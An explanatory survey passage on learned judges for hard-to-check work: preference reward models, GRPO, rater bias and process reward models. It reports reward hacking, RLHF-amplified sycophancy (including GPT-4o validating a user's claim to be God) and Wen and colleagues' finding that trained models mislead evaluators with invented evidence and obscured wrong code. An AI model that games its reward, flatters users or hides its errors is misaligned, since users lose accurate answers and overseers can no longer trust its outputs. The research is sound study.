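# Learned judges where checking is expensive: reward models, process supervision and critics

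## Why checking is expensive and what a learned judge replaces

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that scores or compares answers, usually from another model, replacing a check that is too expensive to run every time. Researchers build these judges from human comparisons, labels on individual reasoning steps, or written criteria. They use the scores to pick the best of several answers and to train the model that wrote them. The method matters most where no quick test can tell a good answer from a bad one, as in legal analysis, research planning or business advice.

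A program can check an answer to 17 times 23 against 391 in a fraction of a second. To check a memo on whether an insurer must pay, someone with legal training has to read it against the policy and the evidence. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean court case in which beneficiaries sued an insurance company after a death. The contract covered only a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Choking would count as external, but a death from an existing medical condition would not. A program could match the memo's last line against the court's order, which dismissed the claim. But two memos can both predict dismissal while only one works through the conditions of the contract, and Lee and colleagues expect legal experts to find that one more useful.

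Ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer, as a proof, a test, an expert panel or later events would establish it. The difficulty of establishing it does not divide neatly between mathematics and everything else. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei sorts tasks by comparing the work of checking them with the work of doing them. A Sudoku that takes long to solve can be checked in moments. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Testing a new diet takes years, though proposing it takes only a sentence. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by writing an answer key or a set of test cases beforehand, which is why the multiplication above is easy to check. Mathematical answers can still take a lot of work to check when they are proofs. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading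 university-level proofs.

### Expert time, delay and disagreement

The most obvious cost of checking is expert time. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts needed over an hour on average to compare deliverables each time. Lawyers can be much quicker. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected about 3,070 judgements from practising attorneys on 30 legal tasks and valued the time at roughly $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. Much of the work was pro bono, so they imputed this value at $1,000 or $125 an hour, depending on who supplied the lawyer. The total also grows with volume. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) estimates that reviewing 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes about 184,000 expert hours, or 92 working years, assuming three reviews per submission and two hours per review.

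Experts also miss issues when they read a paper. In the human evaluation for *FactReview* (2026), graduate students with reviewing experience spent 96 minutes on a paper and found 5.6 of the known issues on average. Participants with software assistance found 9.4 in 25 minutes.

Some answers can't be checked today, however much money is spent, because the event that will decide them hasn't happened yet. *CLaw* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese law, includes a dispute over an "all risks" clause in a cargo insurance policy. In December 1996, a maritime court ordered the insurer to pay about $3.6 million. The insurer appealed, and a higher court issued its own judgment under a 1997 case number. The Supreme People's Court then revoked the appeal judgment and upheld the original one in a ruling with a 2003 case number. A 1996 memo arguing for payment would have counted as right after the first judgment,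 presumably as wrong for some years after the appeal, and as right again after the final ruling.

Waiting for the outcome doesn't always help, either. Yang and colleagues chose not to measure the quality of legal briefs by case outcomes, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts or before an unsympathetic judge, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. Similarly, a sound business recommendation can fail because a competitor moved sooner.

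Graders also disagree about what is right. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. When three people graded answers on German tax law for *SteuerLLM* (2026), they agreed perfectly in only 3 of 20 cases. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed technical documents for compliance with the EU's AI Act and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

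How much experts disagree depends heavily on the question. Two groups of lawyers in Lee and colleagues' study reached an alpha of 0.87, but they had a list of the legal issues, and the dataset left out orders that lie within a judge's discretion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of Nature-family papers, scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a reviewer's point was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was. Even the 86% somewhat overstates their agreement. Cohen's kappa for the same judgments, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28, as happens when most points fall into one category.

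Some benchmark builders include disagreement in the answer key. An insurance test in *Thomson* (2026) has 138 pairs of a policy and a claim, and where the crowd workers who voted on coverage were badly split, the correct answer is "it's ambiguous". But anyone who wants a single verdict on a contested memo needs a panel, which multiplies the expert time required.

### How training uses verdicts

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a repeated loop. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a question and randomly samples several answers. Each answer gets a score. The training algorithm then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated policy generates the answers in the next round.

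A verifiable reward is a score that a fixed rule can compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a version trained only with such rewards. One rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, and for programming tasks a compiler ran the code against test cases. A minor rule rewarded the right format. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

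The algorithm behind this run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Raw scores say little by themselves, since a score of 1 means more on a hard question than on an easy one. The older standard method, PPO, handles this with a second network, about as large as the policy, that estimates what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others in its group:

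advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the policy produces sixteen answers to one question and four are correct, with a score of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly, and a single correct answer among sixteen would get about +3.9. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't affect the update. Because each answer is scored relative to the others, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than older methods use, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. DeepSeekMath's training used 64 per question.

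GRPO also limits how fast the policy may change. It caps the effect of any single update, and it subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy:

KL divergence = average of log(probability of the answer under the trained policy ÷ its probability under the starting policy)

The average is over answers from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy shifts towards answers that the starting policy would rarely produce. In the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek replaced the comparison model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent version rather than from the original.

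All of this requires verdicts faster than any group of experts could give them. Each R1-Zero training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, which makes 32 × 16 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 scored answers. The table below illustrates how much time lawyers would have needed to score those answers if each had been a legal memo. The number of answers comes from the real run, which was on mathematics and code, but the minutes per verdict are assumptions. A working year is 2,000 hours.

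| Training run | Verdicts | Minutes per verdict | Expert hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,400 steps | 5,324,800 | 60 | 5,324,800 | 2,662 |
| 10,400 steps | 5,324,800 | 5 | 443,733 | 222 |
| 400 steps | 204,800 | 60 | 204,800 | 102 |
| 400 steps | 204,800 | 5 | 17,067 | 8.5 |

The table includes the shorter run because a legal task may not need R1-Zero's volume. DeepSeek used scores for general helpfulness only in the last 400 steps of training the full R1 model. A large company could afford one run at the cost in the bottom row, but that cost covers only one hurried expert per answer and no panel for contested answers.

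Human scoring would still delay training, because nobody can collect the verdicts before the current policy has produced the answers. R1-Zero's training drew 8,192 answers at a time, which works out to 650 successive rounds for the full run. With human scorers, each round of updates would have to wait for the verdicts on the latest batch.

### Fitting a judge to a limited number of verdicts

A learned judge is trained on a limited number of expert verdicts and then supplies the rest. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets this out as a research programme. A reward model is trained on a user's feedback and then scores the policy, so the user no longer has to comment on every attempt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as moving human judgement from single instances into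 a reusable evaluator.

The verdicts used to train a judge need not come from people. For R1's helpfulness judge, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs of answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the better answer in each pair. It judged every pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference.

When a learned judge replaces experts, each answer has two scores. The proxy score comes from the judge used to select answers or train the model. The reference score comes from a better measure, such as experts or stronger judges, that the developers kept out of selection and training. Optimisation targets the proxy score, so developers need the reference score to tell whether the answers improved.

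The arrangement assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly, but only for "many tasks". If it holds, a lawyer can recognise a better memo than she could have drafted, and her verdicts can train a policy beyond her own level. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes different grounds for the assumption. People find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it, and in many computational problems finding a solution takes a long search while checking one does not. A legal memo has no such exact check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) states that when quality can only be judged approximately, selection raises the expected quality of an answer but does not guarantee that it is correct.

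Leike and colleagues acknowledged an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer such as "the insurer need not pay" takes about as much work as answering the question from scratch. They proposed asking for an explanation too, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems right for a short argument but less safe for a long memo full of citations, because Wei observed that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

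The assumption is also less reliable for models than for people. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU-Pro and MATH. Without a reference answer, the models verified answers only about as accurately as they generated them, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. These models are all small by current standards, so the exact gap may not carry over to larger ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that checking is easier for a model just because it is easier for a lawyer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that even if applying a standard is easier than producing an answer, someone or something still has to produce the standard.

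The other assumption is that the judge generalises to answers unlike those in its training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain why this is hard in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so any finite set of verdicts covers almost none of them, and training keeps moving the policy towards texts further from that set. The judge therefore has to extrapolate to the same answers that training has selected for their high scores.

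DeepSeekMath warns that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and describes trying to retrain it on fresh answers mixed with 10% of the older data. The KL penalty also helps, by keeping the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. For R1's mathematics and coding tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned judges because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy score without raising real quality. No rule can score a memo on an insurance claim, so a learned judge can't be avoided there.

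Judges for this kind of work take four main forms. A preference reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives a whole answer a single score. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so a false premise early in a memo can lower the score for that step. A critic writes a description of the faults in an answer, which a person or another model can check. A rubric grader marks each item on a task's list of weighted criteria as met or not met.

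## Reward models trained on human preferences

To build a preference reward model, developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They ask for a choice instead of a score because people find choosing easier in some domains, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that choices are just as useful for learning what people want. Raters can also rank several answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, which overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs in as separate examples, this overlap made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they processed all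 the pairs from one prompt together.

The reward model starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer gives a score to every word fragment that could come next. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, such as 1.2, for a prompt and answer together.

At first these numbers are arbitrary. To fit them to the raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

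probability that a person prefers A to B = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The training loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the person actually chose:

loss = −log(probability of the person's choice)

Suppose the reward model gives one insurance memo a score of 1.2 and another 0.4. For this gap of 0.8, the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that a person prefers the first memo. If she does, the loss is 0.37, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If she prefers the second, the loss is 1.17, and training pulls the scores together about 2.2 times as strongly. If many people judge the same pair and 69% of them choose the first memo, these effects cancel out at a gap of 0.8.

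The gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better that answer is. A trivial advantage that every rater notices, such as tidier formatting, can produce a larger gap than a serious legal error that only a third of them catch. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

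Only the difference between scores for the same prompt is meaningful. Adding 10 to both memos' scores leaves the probability at 0.69 and the loss unchanged, and the amount added could differ for every prompt. A memo that scores 1.2 on an insurance question may therefore be no better than one that scores 0.4 on a tax question. A positive score also doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable, because a rater who sees two bad memos still picks one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by people averaged zero, but this sets the zero point only on average. The lack of a fixed zero point does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score anyway, but it matters to a law firm that wants to know whether a memo is good enough to send.

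The basic formula also gives careless mistakes too much weight. If two answers are ten points apart and a rater clicks the wrong one by accident, the loss is about 10, which causes a large correction to the model. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random. This keeps the probability of either choice from falling below 5%, so the loss for the same mistake is about 3.

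### From video clips to written answers

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind first applied reward models trained on human preferences to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Most of the tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand. The method needed so little human time because people could judge a clip in seconds, which they can't do with a legal memo.

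Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to text. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion website, and trained a policy against the resulting reward model. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. On summaries of news articles, which the reward model had never trained on, it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (66.9%).

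InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the wide range of prompts customers submitted, using about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Pairs of raters agreed 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of raters in its training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of other raters with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that it had learned preferences the contractors shared, though they were all hired through the same vendors.

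Disagreement among raters limited how much higher than 72.4% the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model could have been. With a rater agreement rate of 72.6%, a model that always predicted the majority view would match a single rater 72.6% of the time if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, or about 84% of the time if every pair were equally contested. The reward model was therefore between 0.2 and about 11 points below the best possible accuracy, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine where in that range it fell.

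### Accuracy on benchmarks and gains in use

Benchmarks avoid this limit by using answers that are known to be right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and not used in earlier tests. In all but one category, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. This format is stricter than a choice between two answers. If a judge ranked the right answer above a wrong one in 90% of comparisons, and the results were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. In the remaining category, prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers. The reward model has to score all of them above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

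The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, scored 84.1 overall. It scored 98.4 on rejecting off-topic answers, 96.7 on judging whether to comply with unsafe requests, 84.6 on factual accuracy, 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A few lines of code can check such instructions, so there is little reason to use a learned judge for them. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5 overall and 89.8 on mathematics. The general models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

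These scores probably overstate how well reward models judge expert work. Malik and colleagues labeled the factual questions by asking two language models whether each answer was accurate, and kept only the answers on which both models agreed. They spot-checked the results, but the procedure still tends to remove the hard cases.

Later benchmarks come closer to work that is expensive to check. Yang and colleagues describe Long-form RewardBench, which covers answers that must be judged as whole documents and tests whether a reward model's verdict changes with the answer's length or the position of an error. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs answers of similar general quality and tests whether a reward model can identify which one suits a particular user.

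A high benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts better results in use. It does predict them for best-of-n, in which a judge picks the highest-scoring of n sampled answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per question on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result was 0.87.

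The relationship is much weaker when the scores are used to train a policy. The same team ran PPO, the older reinforcement learning method, with 17 reward models on a policy that averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with a top reward model's recipe instead of downloading that reward model.

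Other evidence points the same way:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse training results. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy against a preference reward model.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scores on that benchmark typically exceed 90, and that gains beyond this level did not reliably make the trained policy more helpful.
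- *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a similar finding from RMB, a benchmark of 49 real-world scenarios, where accuracy on pairs correlated only weakly with how well the reward models worked in use.
- In *R-Align* (2026), two judges that reason in text before choosing had comparable scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Both reported steadily rising rewards during training, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed.

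For personal preferences, benchmark rankings only weakly predict how reward models rank in best-of-n or after PPO. The ranking on *Personalized RewardBench* had a correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-n ranking and 0.37 with the ranking after PPO. Neither of the two older personalised datasets it was compared with had a correlation above 0.15.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only which answer scored higher, while training also uses the size of the gap between scores. Malik and colleagues cite work showing that the spread of scores over a policy's answers affects how well the policy learns. Unlike best-of-n, training also changes the answers, and a later section covers how their quality declines as a result.

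### What raters reward

A rater chooses the answer she prefers in the time she has, and her choice may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Length is the easiest bias to measure. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edits made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. The reward model was therefore more biased towards length than the people it imitated.

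Longer summaries can be better because they leave out less. Correcting for length lowered people's preference for the larger policy's summaries over the human-written ones by about 5 points, to roughly 65%, so most of the gain did not come from length.

Raters account for only part of the length bias. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public preference dataset after randomly swapping some of the labels. With half the labels swapped, they contained no information about quality, but the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Reward models seem to rely on length when the labels are uninformative. Larger reward models may be less prone to this bias. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to lengthen the policy's answers, while training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more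 stable.

Raters also favour answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy: the model endorses what the user believes, even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the labels turns into a larger bias in the policy. In the simplest case, answers that agree with the user's false belief all score the same amount higher than answers that correct it. An ideally trained policy then agrees at this rate:

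new rate = p × exp(βd) ÷ (p × exp(βd) + 1 − p)

Here p is how often the starting policy agrees, d is the gap in score, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer over an otherwise equal correction 62% of the time, which gives d ≈ 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the starting policy agrees with the false belief in 30% of its answers (p = 0.3), light training (β = 1) raises this to 41%. Heavier training (β = 4) raises it to 76%, so a fairly mild preference among raters becomes the policy's usual behaviour.

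The result depends heavily on the starting policy. A policy that agrees 1% of the time would agree only 7% of the time after the heavier training, which may be why models still give correct answers on facts they have learned well. In real data, scores vary among agreeable answers and among corrections, and Shapira and colleagues show that averages can then mislead. Even if corrections score higher on average, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can dominate when training is strong enough. In their experiments on several models and datasets, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common.

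In April 2025, OpenAI released an extremely sycophantic update to its widely used model GPT-4o. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an exchange in which the model validated a user's claim to be God. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI account that attributes regressions in behaviour to too much weight on short-term preference signals.

Raters may also not hold their reported preferences firmly. Wu asked 50 people online to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

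This suggests that many raters could have said little to defend their choices. It doesn't show that the recorded choices were wrong, since people made them before the swap and could not see both answers when they explained them. The participants also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Answers that mislead evaluators

If raters miss errors, training can favour answers whose errors are hard to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people in a standard training set-up, without telling the models to mislead anyone or deliberately rewarding them for it.

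In one task, the policy, based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Each question had two possible answers, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained it separately against two reward models. One was a general model trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other was specific to the task and trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. Then 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one.

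The other task was programming. The team had too little human data to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other's. Ten students then had ten minutes to assess each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
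|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of more answers, but correctness barely improved, if at all. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8 for the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, which is worse than guessing.

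The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not being lazy. The model had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, its arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

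The models were small and are now old, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a current system would mislead a lawyer who had an afternoon to check its answer. It does show that ordinary training on ordinary preference data can make errors harder to find. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported a similar result. Training raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to over 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

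### Whether better labels help

The best evidence that accurate labels help comes from the same study by Wen and colleagues. When they rewarded the policy for true correctness, its answers became more correct, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. True correctness was also determined by people, but these people had no time limit. Three to five readers settled the answer to each question, and test writers wrote about 34 tests per program. Because the policy trained directly on those verdicts, the experiment doesn't show that a reward model fitted to a sample of them would have worked as well.

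Giving the raters more time was not enough by itself. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted still rose by 24 points. These people judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, so the reward model may have failed on the new kinds of argument that training produced. Evaluators might also have caught more of the errors if they had had more than three minutes.

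Training and supervising raters seems to help, though none of these studies isolated the effect. In an earlier summarisation project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room, regular feedback and continuous checks of agreement, and reached the 77% agreement reported above, but they changed how they collected data at the same time. Screening raters is less clearly useful. Ouyang and colleagues chose their main raters with a test, and a second group who had not taken it agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3% of the time against 72.6%), though higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because raters can share a mistake.

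Preference training doesn't have to make answers less truthful. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can catch errors like these relatively easily because they have the source text.

Better data can improve a reward model without making it larger. Two Skywork models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 73.1 and 84.1 on RewardBench 2, so the 11-point difference presumably came from the data or the training procedure. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one dataset was better for factual accuracy and another for safety, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Adding more of the same data helps slowly: Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 points of accuracy each time they doubled their comparisons. At that rate, five more points would take roughly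 23 times as much data, and the original set had already taken thousands of hours of raters' time.

Bad labels can also go unnoticed. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had affected the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and that people found it only by manual inspection months after the dataset's release. In his own experiments, randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The small drop is partly a sign of robustness, because random swaps mostly shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If this holds for real rating errors, a team with a limited budget for experts should spend it on the pairs with the smallest gaps.

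Replacing human raters with language models does not remove the bias towards agreement. Wu had fifteen models choose between answers, then pressed them to change their choices. Across the thirteen models with a clean test, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. A labelling program would not normally argue with its judge, but an answer under review might contain the same kind of pressure.

Even a perfect preference label only rates an answer as a whole. Pan and colleagues argue that preference training suits broad qualities such as helpfulness better than multi-step reasoning, where each step has to follow from the ones before. If an expert rejects a ten-page memo because of a false premise on page two, her choice lowers the score of the whole memo without identifying the premise.

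## Process supervision and the scoring of single steps

With process supervision, a person or a program judges each step of an answer separately. An expert who rejects a ten-page memo can then mark the false premise on page two without penalizing the sound reasoning on page one.

A step is one unit of written reasoning. In mathematics it is usually a line, because developers train the policy to start a new line for each step so that a program can split the solution. A step label is a verdict on one step: correct, incorrect, or a number between 0 and 1. A process reward model (PRM) learns from such labels to score each step of a new answer, given the question and everything up to the end of that step. For each step, training minimises

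loss = −(label × log(score) + (1 − label) × log(1 − score))

If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. The PRM can score all the steps of a finished answer in one pass.

### What a step score means

Researchers use the name PRM for judges that estimate different things, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). Some estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate how likely the policy is to reach the right final answer from that step.

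*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a false step scores well when steps are scored by how often the policy goes on to reach the right answer. Asked to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, a solution divides by 3 and then by 7, which leaves 481, and states that 481 is prime. In fact 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40, not 484. A judge of correctness should score the statement near 0. But a policy that double-checks its factors can still reach 40, and if it does so in six attempts out of eight, the false statement scores 0.75. A correct step can also get a low score if the policy usually makes a mistake later on.

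An estimate of eventual success is useful for deciding which unfinished solution to continue. It is less useful to a lawyer, who can't send out a memo containing a false statement of the law, even if most continuations of that draft would have corrected it.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a PRM that allows for later corrections while still penalising the mistake. It tracks the probability that the reasoning so far contains no unresolved error. For each step, it estimates a break probability (that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning) and a repair probability (that the step fixes an existing error):

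new probability = old probability × (1 − break) + (1 − old probability) × repair

Suppose the reasoning about 10101 is valid with probability 0.95 before the claim about 481. If the claim has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0, that probability falls to about 0.10. If the next step finds that 481 = 13 × 37 and has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, it rises to about 0.81. The score right after the false claim stays low, but the finished solution can still score well.

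### Labels from people

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared step labels with outcome labels on grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect. The team discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

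Step labels hardly improved the final answers. When a judge helped choose among 96 solutions to each problem, the error rate was 14.1% with a process reward model and 14.8% with an outcome reward model. The larger differences were in the reasoning. When a policy was trained only on whether its final answer was correct, 12.4% of its solutions with correct final answers contained at least one wrong step. Training against the outcome reward model's scores instead lowered this rate to 5.5%, and the best policy trained with step labels reached 3.8%. These rates are rough because raters disagreed about what counted as an error. The 12.4% is the average of 2.1%, if both raters had to agree on an error, and 22.8%, if one rater was enough.

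An outcome reward model improved the reasoning even though nobody had labelled any steps for it. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores for partial solutions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from, though they caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of harder problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a simulation with a large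 PRM in place of the labellers, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

The best process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model reached 72.9% accuracy, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

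The two judges were trained on different solutions, so the comparison was not controlled. The team therefore trained smaller judges on identical solutions labelled by the large PRM, and those trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues tested only how well the judges selected solutions and did not train a policy with them. MATH is also now an easy test. PRM800K is still widely used, though. Gadetsky and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both trained on its solutions in 2026.

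### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human labellers with repeated sampling. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and compares each final answer with the known one. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and its hard label is 1 because at least one continuation succeeded. If only one had succeeded, the soft label would be 0.125 and the hard label would still be 1.

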